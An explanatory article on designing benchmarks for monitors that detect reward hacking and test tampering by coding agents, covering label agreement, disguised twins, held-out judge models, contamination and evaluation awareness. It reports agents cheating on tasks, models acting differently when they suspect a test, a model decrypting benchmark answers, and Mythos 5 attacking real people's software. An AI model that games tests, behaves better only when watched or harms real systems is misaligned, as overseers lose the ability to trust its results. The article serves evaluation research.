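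Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each person uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

Kappa can look low even when people almost always agree. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, text that tries to override a system's instructions. To check their harmless prompts, they had a second annotator relabel 200 of them without seeing the first annotator's labels or any detector's output. The two annotators agreed on 199. Because both called nearly every prompt harmless, they would have agreed on about 96.6% by chance, so kappa was (0.995 − 0.966)/(1 − 0.966), or 0.85. The engineers should report raw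 agreement as well as kappa.

If the engineers keep a disputed case that may not contain tampering, they could count a correct decision by the judge as an error. But discarding every disputed case may remove the subtlest tampering and make the corpus easier again. A reasonable compromise is to exclude disputed cases from the main rate and report how many there were and how the judge handled them.

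### Subtle reward hacking in TRACE

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a benchmark of 517 coding runs for testing reward hack detectors. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the runs, with instructions to let each hack emerge gradually and to make it visible only to a careful reader. In the 249 benign runs, the agent does similar work properly.

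Three software engineers reviewed the TRACE runs and accepted about 81% of them. Kappa was 0.776 for whether a run contained a hack and 0.820 for the type of hack. The engineers rejected more runs in subjective categories, such as needlessly inefficient code, and the team removed runs on which they disagreed strongly. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but TRACE probably has fewer borderline cases than real work. The review wasn't fully blind, because the instructions for rating realism described the runs as synthetic reward hacks.

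The best model, GPT-5.2, had a "Detection Rate" of 45% when it judged runs one at a time and 63% when it compared several runs in a group. The paper describes the 63% as the share of hacks that the model detected, but it defines Detection Rate as a macro F1 score, which is the average of the F1 scores with hacks and with benign runs as the positive class. The share of hacks detected, or true-positive rate, can't be calculated from this score without more information. The three invented detectors below show how much the two measures can differ on TRACE's 268 hacks and 249 benign runs.

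| Invented detector | Hacks flagged | Benign runs flagged | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely flags anything | 33 (12%) | 0 (0%) | 0.45 |
| Flags almost everything | 255 (95%) | 217 (87%) | 0.45 |
| Flips a coin | About 134 (50%) | About 125 (50%) | 0.50 |

When Claude Opus 4.5 judged runs one at a time, all its flags were correct, but it missed a large share of the hacks. Someone choosing a judge would need to know this, and the macro F1 score doesn't show it.

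The improvement from 45% to 63% suggests that models find hacks more easily when they have other runs to compare. But some of the improvement may come from the mix of cases, because Deshpande and colleagues varied the share of benign runs in a group between 25% and 90%, and macro F1 depends on that share. A score from grouped runs doesn't apply to the company's judge, which reads one run at a time.

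TRACE distinguishes hacks that leave a visible signature, such as an edited test file, from hacks that a reader can recognise only by understanding what the user wanted. An example of the second kind is code that meets all the stated requirements but defeats their purpose. The "Match Rate" measures how often a model that correctly flagged a run also described the right type of hack. Match Rates were between 0.6 and 0.95 for the types with a signature and between 0 and 0.4 for the types that depend on intent. Models therefore struggled to explain hacks that depend on intent, but Match Rates don't measure how many of those hacks the models missed.

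Deshpande and colleagues also read a sample of the models' explanations. When the user in a run had accepted the agent's work without noticing the hack, models often cleared the run, reasoning that the user had approved it. The models made a similar mistake when the agent disclosed a flaw in its code. The company could write twins in which the user thanks the agent for its good work. The run would still contain tampering, because the user never knowingly agreed to the change.

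### Comparing each case with its twin

TRACE has no undisguised versions of its runs, so its low scores could come from subtle hacks, long records or unfamiliar tasks. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by giving models the same case in a plain and a disguised version. It took 980 pieces of Chinese text, some harmful and some not, and replaced characters with look-alikes that people can still read. The model, its instructions and the rest of the text stayed the same.

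Across 176,916 paired evaluations of 12 models, the disguise increased the miss rate on harmful texts by 6.1 percentage points and the rate at which models flagged harmless or unclear texts as harmful by 4.7 points. A test set containing only disguised harmful texts would have shown only the first increase.

Accuracy fell by just 5.0 points, but models kept only 75.7% of the decisions they had got right on the plain versions. Other decisions changed from wrong to right, which offset many of the losses. The company should therefore count how many runs the judge caught in the plain version but missed in the disguised one, as well as compare the total caught in each version. Some verdicts might change even if the judge read an identical run twice, so the engineers should also have it judge the plain runs again to see how often that happens.

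Wang and colleagues varied which words they disguised, too:

| Words disguised | Correct decisions kept | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the words that determine the label | 77.3% | 4.4 points |
| Only the background | 81.6% | 2.1 points |
| Both | 68.3% | 8.5 points |

Disguising the important words did more damage, but disguising only the background also did some. The company's judge might likewise miss a twin because the whole run looks unfamiliar. To check, the engineers can make similar changes to parts of the run unrelated to the tampering.

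In the human checks, two people who saw the altered characters on their own identified the original in 99.13% of their answers, so the disguise had left the characters readable. The labels were much less certain. Two annotators labelled all 980 texts, and their kappa was only 0.333 before the team reviewed the disagreements. The low agreement weakens the absolute error rates more than the paired comparison, because both versions of a text have the same label. However, a wrong label would still make an improvement look like a decline.

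### Disguise or missing evidence

The tampering in a disguised case should be hard for a careless reader to spot, but a careful reader should be able to find it. If the record no longer contains the evidence, nobody could identify the tampering, so a miss can't be used to assess the judge's skill.

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) tested both situations. They collected 3,632 runs in which agents had cheated on command-line tasks and 2,352 legitimate runs. GPT-5.4 gave each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1 and also scored two altered versions of every cheating run.

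| Version of the cheating runs | What the judge reads | True-positive rate at a 5% false-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The agent's reasoning, actions and results | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Sanitized | The same actions, with reasoning that no longer mentions cheating | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Stripped | Actions and results, with no commentary | 0.44 | 0.92 |

The sanitized version disguises the cheating by removing the agent's open statements about it while keeping all the agent's actions. Without those statements, the judge's performance fell by 20 percentage points. AUROC fell most for two types of cheating that look a lot like legitimate work: using a trivially simple method that happens to pass, and meeting the letter of the instructions but not their intent.

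The stripped version, which lowered the rate by another 18 points, withholds evidence. Commentary can show whether an agent chose a crude method because it misunderstood the task or because it knew the method would pass the tests. Without commentary, some runs may be impossible to classify. The 0.44 could therefore reflect both cheating that the judge should have recognised from the actions alone and cheating that no one could have. Bercovich and colleagues could have separated the two by asking people to label the stripped runs, but they don't report doing so.

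The stripped version may still be the right test for companies whose judge doesn't see the agent's reasoning in normal use, since the judge's score there will be closer to 0.44 than to 0.82. But when the record lacks the evidence, a better judge wouldn't help, and the company would need to record more of the agent's work.

The size of the drop may be misleading for two reasons. First, the average suspicion score for the legitimate runs is 0.1777 in all three comparisons, so the team apparently didn't alter those runs. The judge was comparing cheating runs without commentary to legitimate runs with it, and the lack of commentary may itself have changed how suspicious a run looked. Second, the agents were told to look for ways to pass without solving the task. They probably wrote more openly about cheating in their reasoning than an agent that cheats unprompted would, which would exaggerate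 the effect of removing that reasoning.

AUROC fell only from 0.97 to 0.92, while the true-positive rate at a 5% false-positive rate almost halved. AUROC fell less because it averages over every possible cut-off, including many the company would never use. The engineers should compare plain and disguised runs at the cut-off they intend to use.

Obvious wording can also inflate scores on behaviour benchmarks. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) tested ten models on harmful requests with the overt trigger words removed. The mean rate of unsafe responses rose from 3.86% to 87.54% for AdvBench requests and from 10.55% to 79.10% for HarmBench requests. A low failure rate on plainly worded requests is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse the same requests in other words.

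### Hard harmless cases

The company's judge flagged 1 of 40 honest runs, but this is reassuring only if some of those runs looked like tampering. Shire and Kim's best detector of prompt injection had an F1 above 0.98 and flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but it flagged 31% of 872 difficult ones, which came from public collections and touched on subjects such as security or instructions for AI systems. Wrong labels can't explain this rate, because the first annotator had doubts about only 3 of the 200 prompts in the label check.

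A different cut-off would not have solved the problem. About a third of the difficult harmless prompts scored 0.9 or higher, so the detector was wrong about them with high confidence. When Shire and Kim tried every cut-off that kept F1 at 0.95 or above, the lowest false-positive rate on the 872 prompts averaged 23%. They chose these prompts for their subject matter, so neither figure estimates the detector's false-positive rate in everyday use.

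The source of the harmless cases mattered as much as their difficulty. Shire and Kim had also written 600 difficult harmless prompts. They retrained the detector with 419 extra examples of the same kind and measured its false-positive rate again.

| Difficult harmless prompts | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 600 that the team wrote | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| 872 from public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% |

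Anyone who tested the new detector only on the team's own prompts would have thought the problem was solved. The company could make the same mistake if its engineers wrote all the harmless cases and then adjusted the instructions given to the judge until the judge cleared them. They should also collect real runs in which an agent had a good reason to change a test, and report the false-positive rate on those runs separately.

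Another way to get difficult harmless cases is to build them from the positive ones. Yang and colleagues paired each of their 1,505 cases of misbehaviour with a harmless answer to the same request. Every request appears once with each label, so a detector that reads only the request can do no better than chance. Most of the 22 models they tested showed a trade-off, in which a lower miss rate came with a higher false-alarm rate. (The miss rate is one minus the true-positive rate.)

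Pramod and colleagues made even closer matches by cutting harmful runs short and writing new endings in which the agent refuses to continue. They made three of these "refusal twins" for each of 548 harmful runs, 1,644 in total. The company could similarly write a run in which the agent considers loosening a test, decides against it and fixes the bug. This run would share much of its vocabulary with a case of tampering but would be harmless.

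Where the engineers cut the run affects the label, though. Pramod and colleagues made three twins, cutting one at the agent's first harmful step, one at the step where it commits to the overall goal, and one somewhere in between. In one example, the agent sends a phishing email and collects passwords long before it commits to passing on the stolen data. If it refuses only at that later step, the run still contains serious misconduct, and a monitor would be right to flag it. A refusal twin is harmless only if the agent refuses before doing anything wrong, so harmless cases need the same blind labelling as disguised ones.

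### A perfect false-positive rate

Easy harmless cases can produce a false-positive rate of zero, just as easy positive cases can produce a perfect true-positive rate. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) tested SkillFortify, a scanner for malicious "skills", which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities. The scanner caught 250 of 270 malicious skills and flagged none of 270 benign ones.

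SkillFortify raised no false alarms, even though its tendency to overestimate what a skill can do should cause some. Bhardwaj attributes this partly to the threshold for reporting a problem and partly to the benign skills, which a program had generated to contain no malicious behaviour. Real skills often run other programs or connect to the internet for good reasons, and Bhardwaj says they would be a "sterner test".

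The 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate is 0 to 1.4%, but it accounts only for chance variation among skills generated in the same way.

### Freezing the set

Once the labels are settled, the engineers should freeze the cases so that nobody can adjust them in response to the results. Shire and Kim published a checksum for each file, a short code that is calculated from the file's contents and changes if anyone alters them. The company can store its checksums with a date, along with the judge's instructions and cut-off. It should also record how the engineers will count unreadable replies from the judge, since they could otherwise choose the rule that gives the better score.

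If the engineers discover that a frozen label is wrong, they can correct it in a new version, explain the change and report the judge's rates on both versions. They should check the cases the judge got right as carefully as the ones it got wrong. Checking only the ones it got wrong would remove labelling mistakes that count against the judge and leave those that count in its favour.

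## Repeating the test with a held-out model

Most engineers would probably ask a language model to draft the dozens of disguised cases, discard the ones that were too easy for a model, and adjust the judge's instructions until its verdicts looked right. If the judge runs on the model that did this work, its detection rate may be too high or too low for reasons unrelated to how well it recognises tampering. The engineers can check for this by repeating the test with a held-out model, one they didn't use to build the benchmark.

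### The parts a model can play

A model can write the cases, filter them, or act as the trial detector while engineers tune the instructions and the cut-off. It can also judge other models' answers or take the test itself, which are the same role in a detector benchmark. A model that has two of these roles can get a biased score.

| Parts played by one model | Likely effect on its score |
|---|---|
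| Writes the cases and takes the test | Too high, because the cases suit it |
| Filters out the cases it gets right, then takes the test | Too low |
| Filters out the cases it gets wrong, then takes the test | Too high |
| Acts as the trial detector during tuning, then takes the test on the same cases | Too high |
| Judges its own answers | Often too high, but this varies between models |

*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) has the tuning problem, because its thresholds came from the same corpus as its results. The paper describes its cut-off as "fitted, not estimated" and says its confidence intervals don't capture the resulting optimistic bias.

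In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how models score on benchmarks they wrote themselves. Seven models each wrote a maths benchmark and a language benchmark, and every model took all of them. To allow for differences in difficulty, the team divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a set of reference models. They then compared this ratio with the model's ratio on a human-written benchmark. On average, models did better on their own benchmarks by about 10% of the reference accuracy in maths and 6% in language.

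Most of this advantage came from mistakes in the answer key. A model that gets a sum wrong when it writes the key tends to make the same mistake when it takes the test, and the scorer marks the wrong answer correct. Yuan and colleagues attribute 67% of the bias in maths and 80% in language to such errors, and the rest to familiar topics and a familiar writing style. The blind labelling by people described in the previous section should therefore remove much of the advantage.

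The bias grows when the model that wrote the test texts also judges the results. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had three models write texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, translate all the texts into English and rank the three translations of each. When an independent program scored the translations, each model placed 0.09 to 0.24 ranks higher on its own texts than on the other models' texts. When the models also did the judging, this advantage was 0.26 to 0.55 ranks, and on average each model ranked its own translations first.

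Evidence is mixed on whether models that only judge their own answers favour them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every medical judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the preference was no longer significant after the study controlled for the quality of what each judge had selected and how harshly it marked. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a comparison of 20 judges in which eight favoured their own work and nine marked it down. Engineers can't rely on a standard correction, so they have to measure the bias in their own benchmark.

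### Crossing writers with detectors

The simplest way to measure it uses two models from different developers, A and B. Each writes 40 tampered runs from the same instructions, and people confirm the labels. A judge built on A and a judge built on B then each read all 80 runs. The results might look like this:

| | Caught by judge A | Caught by judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tampered runs written by A | 40 (100%) | 34 (85%) |
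| 40 tampered runs written by B | 32 (80%) | 38 (95%) |

Both judges catch 72 of the 80 runs, so neither is better overall. But judge A catches 100% of the runs that A wrote and 80% of the runs that B wrote, while judge B catches 85% and 95% respectively. Judge A therefore leads by 15 points on A's runs and trails by 15 on B's. If authorship made no difference, the gap between the judges would be about the same on both sets of runs, even if one judge were better or one set harder. Each judge does better on its own model's runs, by 20 points for A and 10 for B, an average advantage of 15 points. Engineers who had tested only judge A on A's runs would have reported a 100% catch rate.

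The engineers need a second table for honest runs, because judge A might flag runs written by A more often even when they are honest. They also need runs hard enough that at least one judge misses some, because if both catch all 80, the results can't show whether authorship matters.

A crossed design can also provide evidence that a benchmark lacks a suspected flaw. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), three models answered the same questions, and two of those models' families also supplied judges. The study measured how far each judge's scores departed from a human's on the same answers, then subtracted the average departure among judges from other families. The difference was at most 0.035 standard deviations for any family, which chance could easily explain.

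### Selecting cases against a model

Engineers who want harder test cases often run a model on a large pool and keep the cases it fails. The model scores zero on those cases by construction, and it failed some of them only by chance.

Suppose a judge has a blind spot that makes it miss 20 of 420 tampered runs every time, and has a 95% chance of catching each of the other 400. It will miss about 40 runs, 20 because of the blind spot and about 20 by chance. The engineers keep those 40 as their hard set.

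| | Catches in the full pool | Catches in the hard set |
|---|---|---|
| The judge, when the engineers select the runs | 90% | 0% |
| The same judge, tested again | 90% | 48% |
| An equally good judge with unrelated blind spots | 90% | 90% |

The rise from 0% to 48% is regression to the mean. The first judge missed half of these runs by chance and is unlikely to miss as many that way again. The remaining gap between 48% and 90% comes from the first judge's blind spot, which doesn't make the runs any harder for the second judge. Anyone who compared the two judges on the hard set would wrongly conclude that the second was much better.

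Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this effect in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using 18 models and four tests of language understanding. They used each model in turn as the "adversary". They trained many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representation of the texts, removed the test examples that these classifiers usually got right, and repeated this until few more examples dropped out. Then they scored separately trained versions of all 18 models on the remaining examples.

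Filtering with a stronger adversary generally lowered all models' scores. On one test, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but after filtering with the strongest adversary none scored above 45%, where guessing would get about a third. The adversary's own score fell most. When Phang and colleagues tested a model on examples filtered with the same base model, it nearly always dropped several places in the ranking and never rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which already ranked too low to drop that far. There were similar signs in ANLI, a dataset whose writers had tried to fool particular models.

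The filtering also made the ranking of the models depend on the choice of adversary, partly because the scores had bunched together near chance. The stronger the adversary, the more the human labellers had disagreed about the surviving examples. Some of those examples may have been ambiguous or mislabelled, so a model's correct answer could be marked wrong. Phang and colleagues advise against using the adversary to measure how difficult the resulting dataset is.

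### A filter that worked for one model

Engineers also filter out shortcuts by dropping every case that a model can solve from part of the input. They treat the remaining cases as clean. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) tests whether a set filtered with one model stays clean for other models.

Ovcharov started with 11,990 four-option multiple-choice questions from the examination for Ukrainian judges. With the question hidden, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the right option 38.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Ovcharov showed the model only the options for each question, in eight random orders, and dropped the questions it got right at least five times, which left 8,128.

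Haiku scored 0.204 on these items with the questions hidden. This is below chance because the filter had kept items on which Haiku tended to choose a wrong option. Luck explains little of the low score, since it comes from a new run after the filtering and a repeat in November gave 0.206. GPT-5.6, which was not used for filtering, scored 0.515 on the same items with the questions hidden.

Judging from its scores on the kept items and on a sample of the dropped ones, GPT-5.6 would have scored about 0.60 on the full set. The filter therefore lowered its score by about 9 points and Haiku's by about 18. The filter did remove items that other models could also guess, since 11 of the 12 other models scored between 0.518 and 0.789 on the sample of dropped items. But it left many items that a stronger model could guess.

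The choice of held-out model decided whether anyone would notice. Some models prefer a particular answer position, which can earn points without any reading. (Llama 3.1 8B chose A 92% of the time and scored 0.292, because A was right more often than the other letters.) Ovcharov subtracted what each model's habit would earn by itself:

| Model | Score with the question hidden | Excess over its position habit |
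|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.515 | +0.265 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.493 | +0.240 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.349 | +0.105 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.320 | +0.081 |
| 14 other held-out models | 0.225 to 0.292 | At most +0.031 |
| Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 0.204 | −0.043 |

Someone who had checked the filtered set with Nova Pro or Qwen3 32B would have declared it clean. Memorisation of the published questions doesn't seem to explain the large excesses, because the models did no better on items whose hidden wording they could reproduce. GPT-5.6 also took a Swiss law examination with the questions hidden. The answer options only refer to statements in the question, such as "i and iii". It scored 0.228, so it had no advantage when the options contained no clues.

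Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies and accepting a smaller set of questions. The result comes from one question bank and one filter, so the size of the effect may not carry over to tampering. If the engineers drop every run that a small model can classify from the user's request alone, they should still run the same check by trying a stronger model on the requests that remain.

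### A filter that keeps the successes

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) filtered in the opposite direction for *JMedEthicBench*, which tests whether models refuse unethical medical requests in Japanese. Five models wrote 3,350 requests, another five responded to them, and the team kept the 1,935 that at least two of the second five had refused. Newer models from the same families may well refuse the same requests, so the filter could raise their scores.

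Liu and colleagues tested for this by comparing 15 models from the filtering families with three models from other developers. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is safest, the 15 models averaged about 7.3 and the other three 6.2. A rank test found no significant difference (p = 0.30), and the researchers conclude that the scores reflect real differences in safety. But their 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.03 to 2.11 points. In the same study, medical training lowered the safety scores of two models by 1.10 and 1.55 points, which the researchers treat as important. The comparison is therefore compatible with a filtering effect larger than either of those drops. With only three models from other developers, the test was likely to find no significant difference even if the filtering had affected the scores.

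The interval also can't isolate the filter's effect, because the families may differ in safety for other reasons. All four families took part in the filtering, but the Claude and GPT models averaged about 8.8, while the Gemini and DeepSeek models scored below the outsiders. To isolate the effect, the team could filter the original 3,350 requests again with other families and see whose scores change.

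Liu and colleagues could examine the effect of authorship more directly, because several models had written the test conversations. They subtracted each model's average and each question's average from the scores, then compared models on conversations from their own family and from others. Gemini and Qwen models showed no detectable difference. Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on conversations written by a Claude model. Perhaps Claude writes attacks that work well on Claude. But the subtraction could produce the same result if the Claude-written conversations were easier for every model, because Claude models were already close to the top of the scale and had little room to stay ahead of the average on easy questions.

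### Holding out a source

Cases from one source tend to share a format, a set of tasks and a labelling method, and a detector can come to depend on these as well. So the engineers should also test the judge on cases from a source that nobody used during development.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as detectors of reward hacking on 5,021 cases from six public collections. Two of the collections, MALT and TRACE, contain long runs in which an agent uses tools over many turns. Four strong detectors had true-positive rates 24.7 to 28.4 percentage points lower on those two than on the other four. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, since their 95% intervals all lie between 20 and 34 points.

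Quan and colleagues nevertheless call the comparison descriptive. The collections differ in their tasks, run lengths and mix of hacks, and in how people elicited the hacks and checked the labels. All of these change together, so the result can't show that tool use made the hacks harder to detect. The pooled score is still a poor guide to performance on long agent runs, since Qwen 3.5 Flash had an AUROC of 0.962 overall but 0.878 on MALT and TRACE.

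Such a comparison needs a separate column for the true-positive rate, because accuracy can rise even when a detector misses more hacks. The accuracy of GPT-5 Nano, a weaker detector, was 9.4 points higher on MALT and TRACE, even though its true-positive rate was 15.3 points lower. The reported figures imply that its false-positive rate was also about 35 points lower, which more than offset the effect of the missed hacks on accuracy.

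A detector trained on the same sources as its test cases can score far higher than it would on other sources. The team trained a small model on some cases from six collections and tested it on other cases from the same collections, and its AUROC was 0.997. When the team left one collection out of training and tested the model on that one, the average AUROC was 0.895. On one of the six, School of Reward Hacks, training lowered the AUROC from 0.869 to 0.729.

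The fall can be much larger. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated images on two corpora. One detector, AIDE-PROGAN, separated 1,000 real faces from 1,000 generated ones with an AUROC of 0.9961. On a second corpus of 80 screenshots, it scored 0.4563, with a 95% interval of 0.33 to 0.59, so it may have done no better than chance. Singh and colleagues attribute its success on the faces to its training on images from ProGAN, a generator of the same general type as StyleGAN, which produced the generated faces.

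They also found another possible explanation: in the files they sampled, all the real faces had one JPEG compression setting and all the generated faces had another, so a program could have sorted them by that setting alone. The screenshots had no such clue. The team could test this explanation by compressing all the faces identically and scoring them again, but it has not done so. The first result doesn't carry over to the screenshots in the second corpus, but the reason is still unclear.

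A suitable second source for the company would be tampering by a different agent on a different project. The engineers should first convert both sets of runs to the same format, so that a difference in layout can't explain a lower rate, and then report the results for each source separately.

### Choosing the held-out model

The held-out judge should run on a model from a different developer. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* cites an experiment with four families of open models in which judges favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points, even though no judge scored its own output. Using a different developer doesn't guarantee independence, however. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models that behave like them. The engineers can check whether the two judges share blind spots by measuring how often both miss the same runs in a separate set of cases.

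The held-out model should also be at least as capable as the model it is checking. Most of the models in Ovcharov's study were too weak to exploit what the filter had left behind. In a detector benchmark, if the held-out judge catches 30 of the 40 tampered runs, the engineers can't tell whether the runs suited the original judge or the new judge is worse. They should compare the two judges beforehand on cases that neither model helped to make.

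The held-out judge should be a model that nobody used while developing the benchmark, even to draft a few cases or settle a disputed label. The engineers should record the name and version of every model they used and what they used it for. If they revise the cases after seeing the held-out judge's results, that judge is no longer held out, and the next version of the benchmark needs a new one.

The comparison is unfair if the new judge uses instructions that the engineers wrote for the old one. They should tune both judges equally on separate cases, and set each cut-off so that both judges have the same false-positive rate on a separate set of honest runs. Otherwise, a lower detection rate might reflect only a stricter cut-off or an unfamiliar prompt.

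If the held-out judge also catches all 40 tampered runs, the engineers know the original judge isn't the only model that can catch them. They still don't know whether the runs are hard, because a deleted test file is obvious to almost any model. The two models were probably trained on much of the same public text, possibly including the test cases, and may share blind spots that neither result would reveal. If the held-out judge catches fewer runs, the cause could be a quirk of that one model. To find out, the engineers would need several held-out models from different developers, or a crossed design in which the held-out model's developer also supplies a writer.

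## Keeping the cases unfamiliar to the models tested

A benchmark can pass every check described so far and still stop catching the behaviour it targets a year later, because the same cases are being run on new models. Suppose the company publishes its 40 bug-fixing tasks and later finds that every new coding agent completes them without tampering. The agents may have become more honest, but there are four other explanations.

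| What has changed | How it would show in the results |
|---|---|
| The cases have entered the training data | Newer models score differently on published cases than on equivalent unpublished ones, while models trained before publication don't |
| Developers chose the model version by its score | The chosen version does worse on new cases than on the ones used to choose it |
| Models recognise the test | Behaviour changes when engineers add or remove signs of testing, or differs from behaviour in comparable real work |
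| Abler agents pass without doing the task | Scores stay high, but the records show another route to the answer, and scores fall when engineers close it |

### Cases in the training data

Once a case is public, its answer can spread. Answers to BrowseComp, which tests whether models can find obscure information online, have leaked into academic papers, blog posts and code repositories. An agent searching the web during the test can find them even if it never saw them in training. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

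A simple check is to ask a model about the cases without showing them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers did this with a benchmark of 21 software bugs. Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, but at most one of the 11 disclosed afterwards. The researchers also asked about made-up bugs. Claude Sonnet 5 claimed to recall these about as often as real ones, so its three apparent recalls of real bugs were probably guesses.

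Memory didn't explain all of the newer models' success. There were nine bugs that no model recalled. Working from the source code, Sonnet 4.5 found none of these, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five. Of the other 12, which at least one model had recalled, they found one, four and ten respectively. Mythos 5.2 did better on the recalled bugs, but there were too few bugs to tell how much of that came from memory. A model may also have trained on a bug that it can't describe when asked.

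Familiar cases don't necessarily make a model look safer. In 2026 a research group tested several models on a published scenario in which a model under pressure can help with insider trading but should refuse. The group wrote 200 new versions intended to have the same meaning: 50 much shorter than the original, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. It ran the original and each new version 100 times on each model and counted how often the model helped.

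| Model | How often it helped with insider trading |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Never, on any version |
| Llama 2 | More often as versions approached the original's length, and still often on much longer ones |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Most often on the original and versions of similar length |
| Qwen 3 | 0% on much shorter versions, about 30% on slightly shorter ones |
| Llama 3.3 | 1% on shorter versions, over 85% on the original |

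The group suspects that the published text entered the training data and now triggers the bad behaviour in some newer models. Contamination would then make these models look worse than they are, the reverse of the usual worry. But the newer models also misbehaved more on rewritten versions about as long as the original, so memory of the exact wording can't be the whole explanation. The much shorter versions may have lost some of the pressure that makes the trade tempting. The group leaves the cause open. Its results are better evidence that a single published prompt is a poor basis for a safety score, because Llama 3.3 looks dangerous or nearly perfect depending on the version.

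### Choosing a model by its score

Developers run safety tests on checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. If they adjust the training until a checkpoint passes and then release that checkpoint, it is certain to have passed. A critic of Anthropic's published safety assessment of Claude Opus 4 argued that such a pass is weak evidence that the model is well behaved, because it would also have passed if it had learned to behave only in situations like the test cases, or if it were hiding its behaviour from the testers.

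Luck can produce the same result. Suppose ten checkpoints all tamper in 5% of tasks. Each has a 13% chance of completing 40 tasks without tampering, so there is a 75% chance that at least one of the ten gets a perfect score. If the developers release that one, it will tamper in about two of the next 40 tasks. (Checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, so luck would probably help less than this in practice.)

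People who had worked on the assessment gave the best reply. They said they hadn't trained the model against a fixed set of alignment cases in the way the critic described, and where training had drawn heavily on one evaluation, they relied more on other evaluations. Their testers also changed methods as they went, and they had examined early checkpoints, in which a deceptive model would probably have revealed its deception at some point.

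This answers much of the criticism of that particular release, but not the general argument. One author conceded that the problem recurs with adaptive testing, because developers could keep adjusting a model until their best testers found nothing. The team also hadn't held any evaluation in reserve until the end. A developer who wants a result unaffected by earlier adjustments has to reserve an evaluation and can use it only once. If the model fails and the developer fixes it and reruns the test, the test has become part of the selection process.

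### Tests that models recognise

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. In 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

This figure means that the test offers very little evidence of what the model does when the possibility of a test doesn't occur to it. It doesn't mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of cases, or that it misbehaves elsewhere. A model can consider the possibility of a test and dismiss it, or conclude that it is being tested and do what it would have done anyway. There is also no comparable figure for ordinary work, where a cautious model might sometimes wonder the same thing.

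In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen compared a test of whether agents respect warnings with similar situations in real coding sessions. All six models did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test cases, compared with 5% to 24% in real use.

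The models' success depended more on what they thought the test was about than on whether they recognised it as a test. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then found in an experiment that telling agents only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, while telling them the right or the wrong purpose moved their scores substantially in opposite directions. The match between test cases and real sessions is approximate, so the size of the gap is less certain than the experimental result.

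Other models react differently. peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) added one line to a task that tempts agents to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one task and peralice calls the work tentative, but a drop as large as Fable 5.2's would make a benchmark's results look much more reassuring than they should.

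Since the effect can go either way, engineers have to measure it for each model. They can run the same tasks with and without a line that announces a test, and with lines that state different purposes. Knowing how often a model recognises tests is not enough. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 links awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, but gives little idea of whether that awareness made the choices better or worse.

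Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Their paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which that model attacked real people's software during a security test. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds for this were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

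### Passing without doing the task

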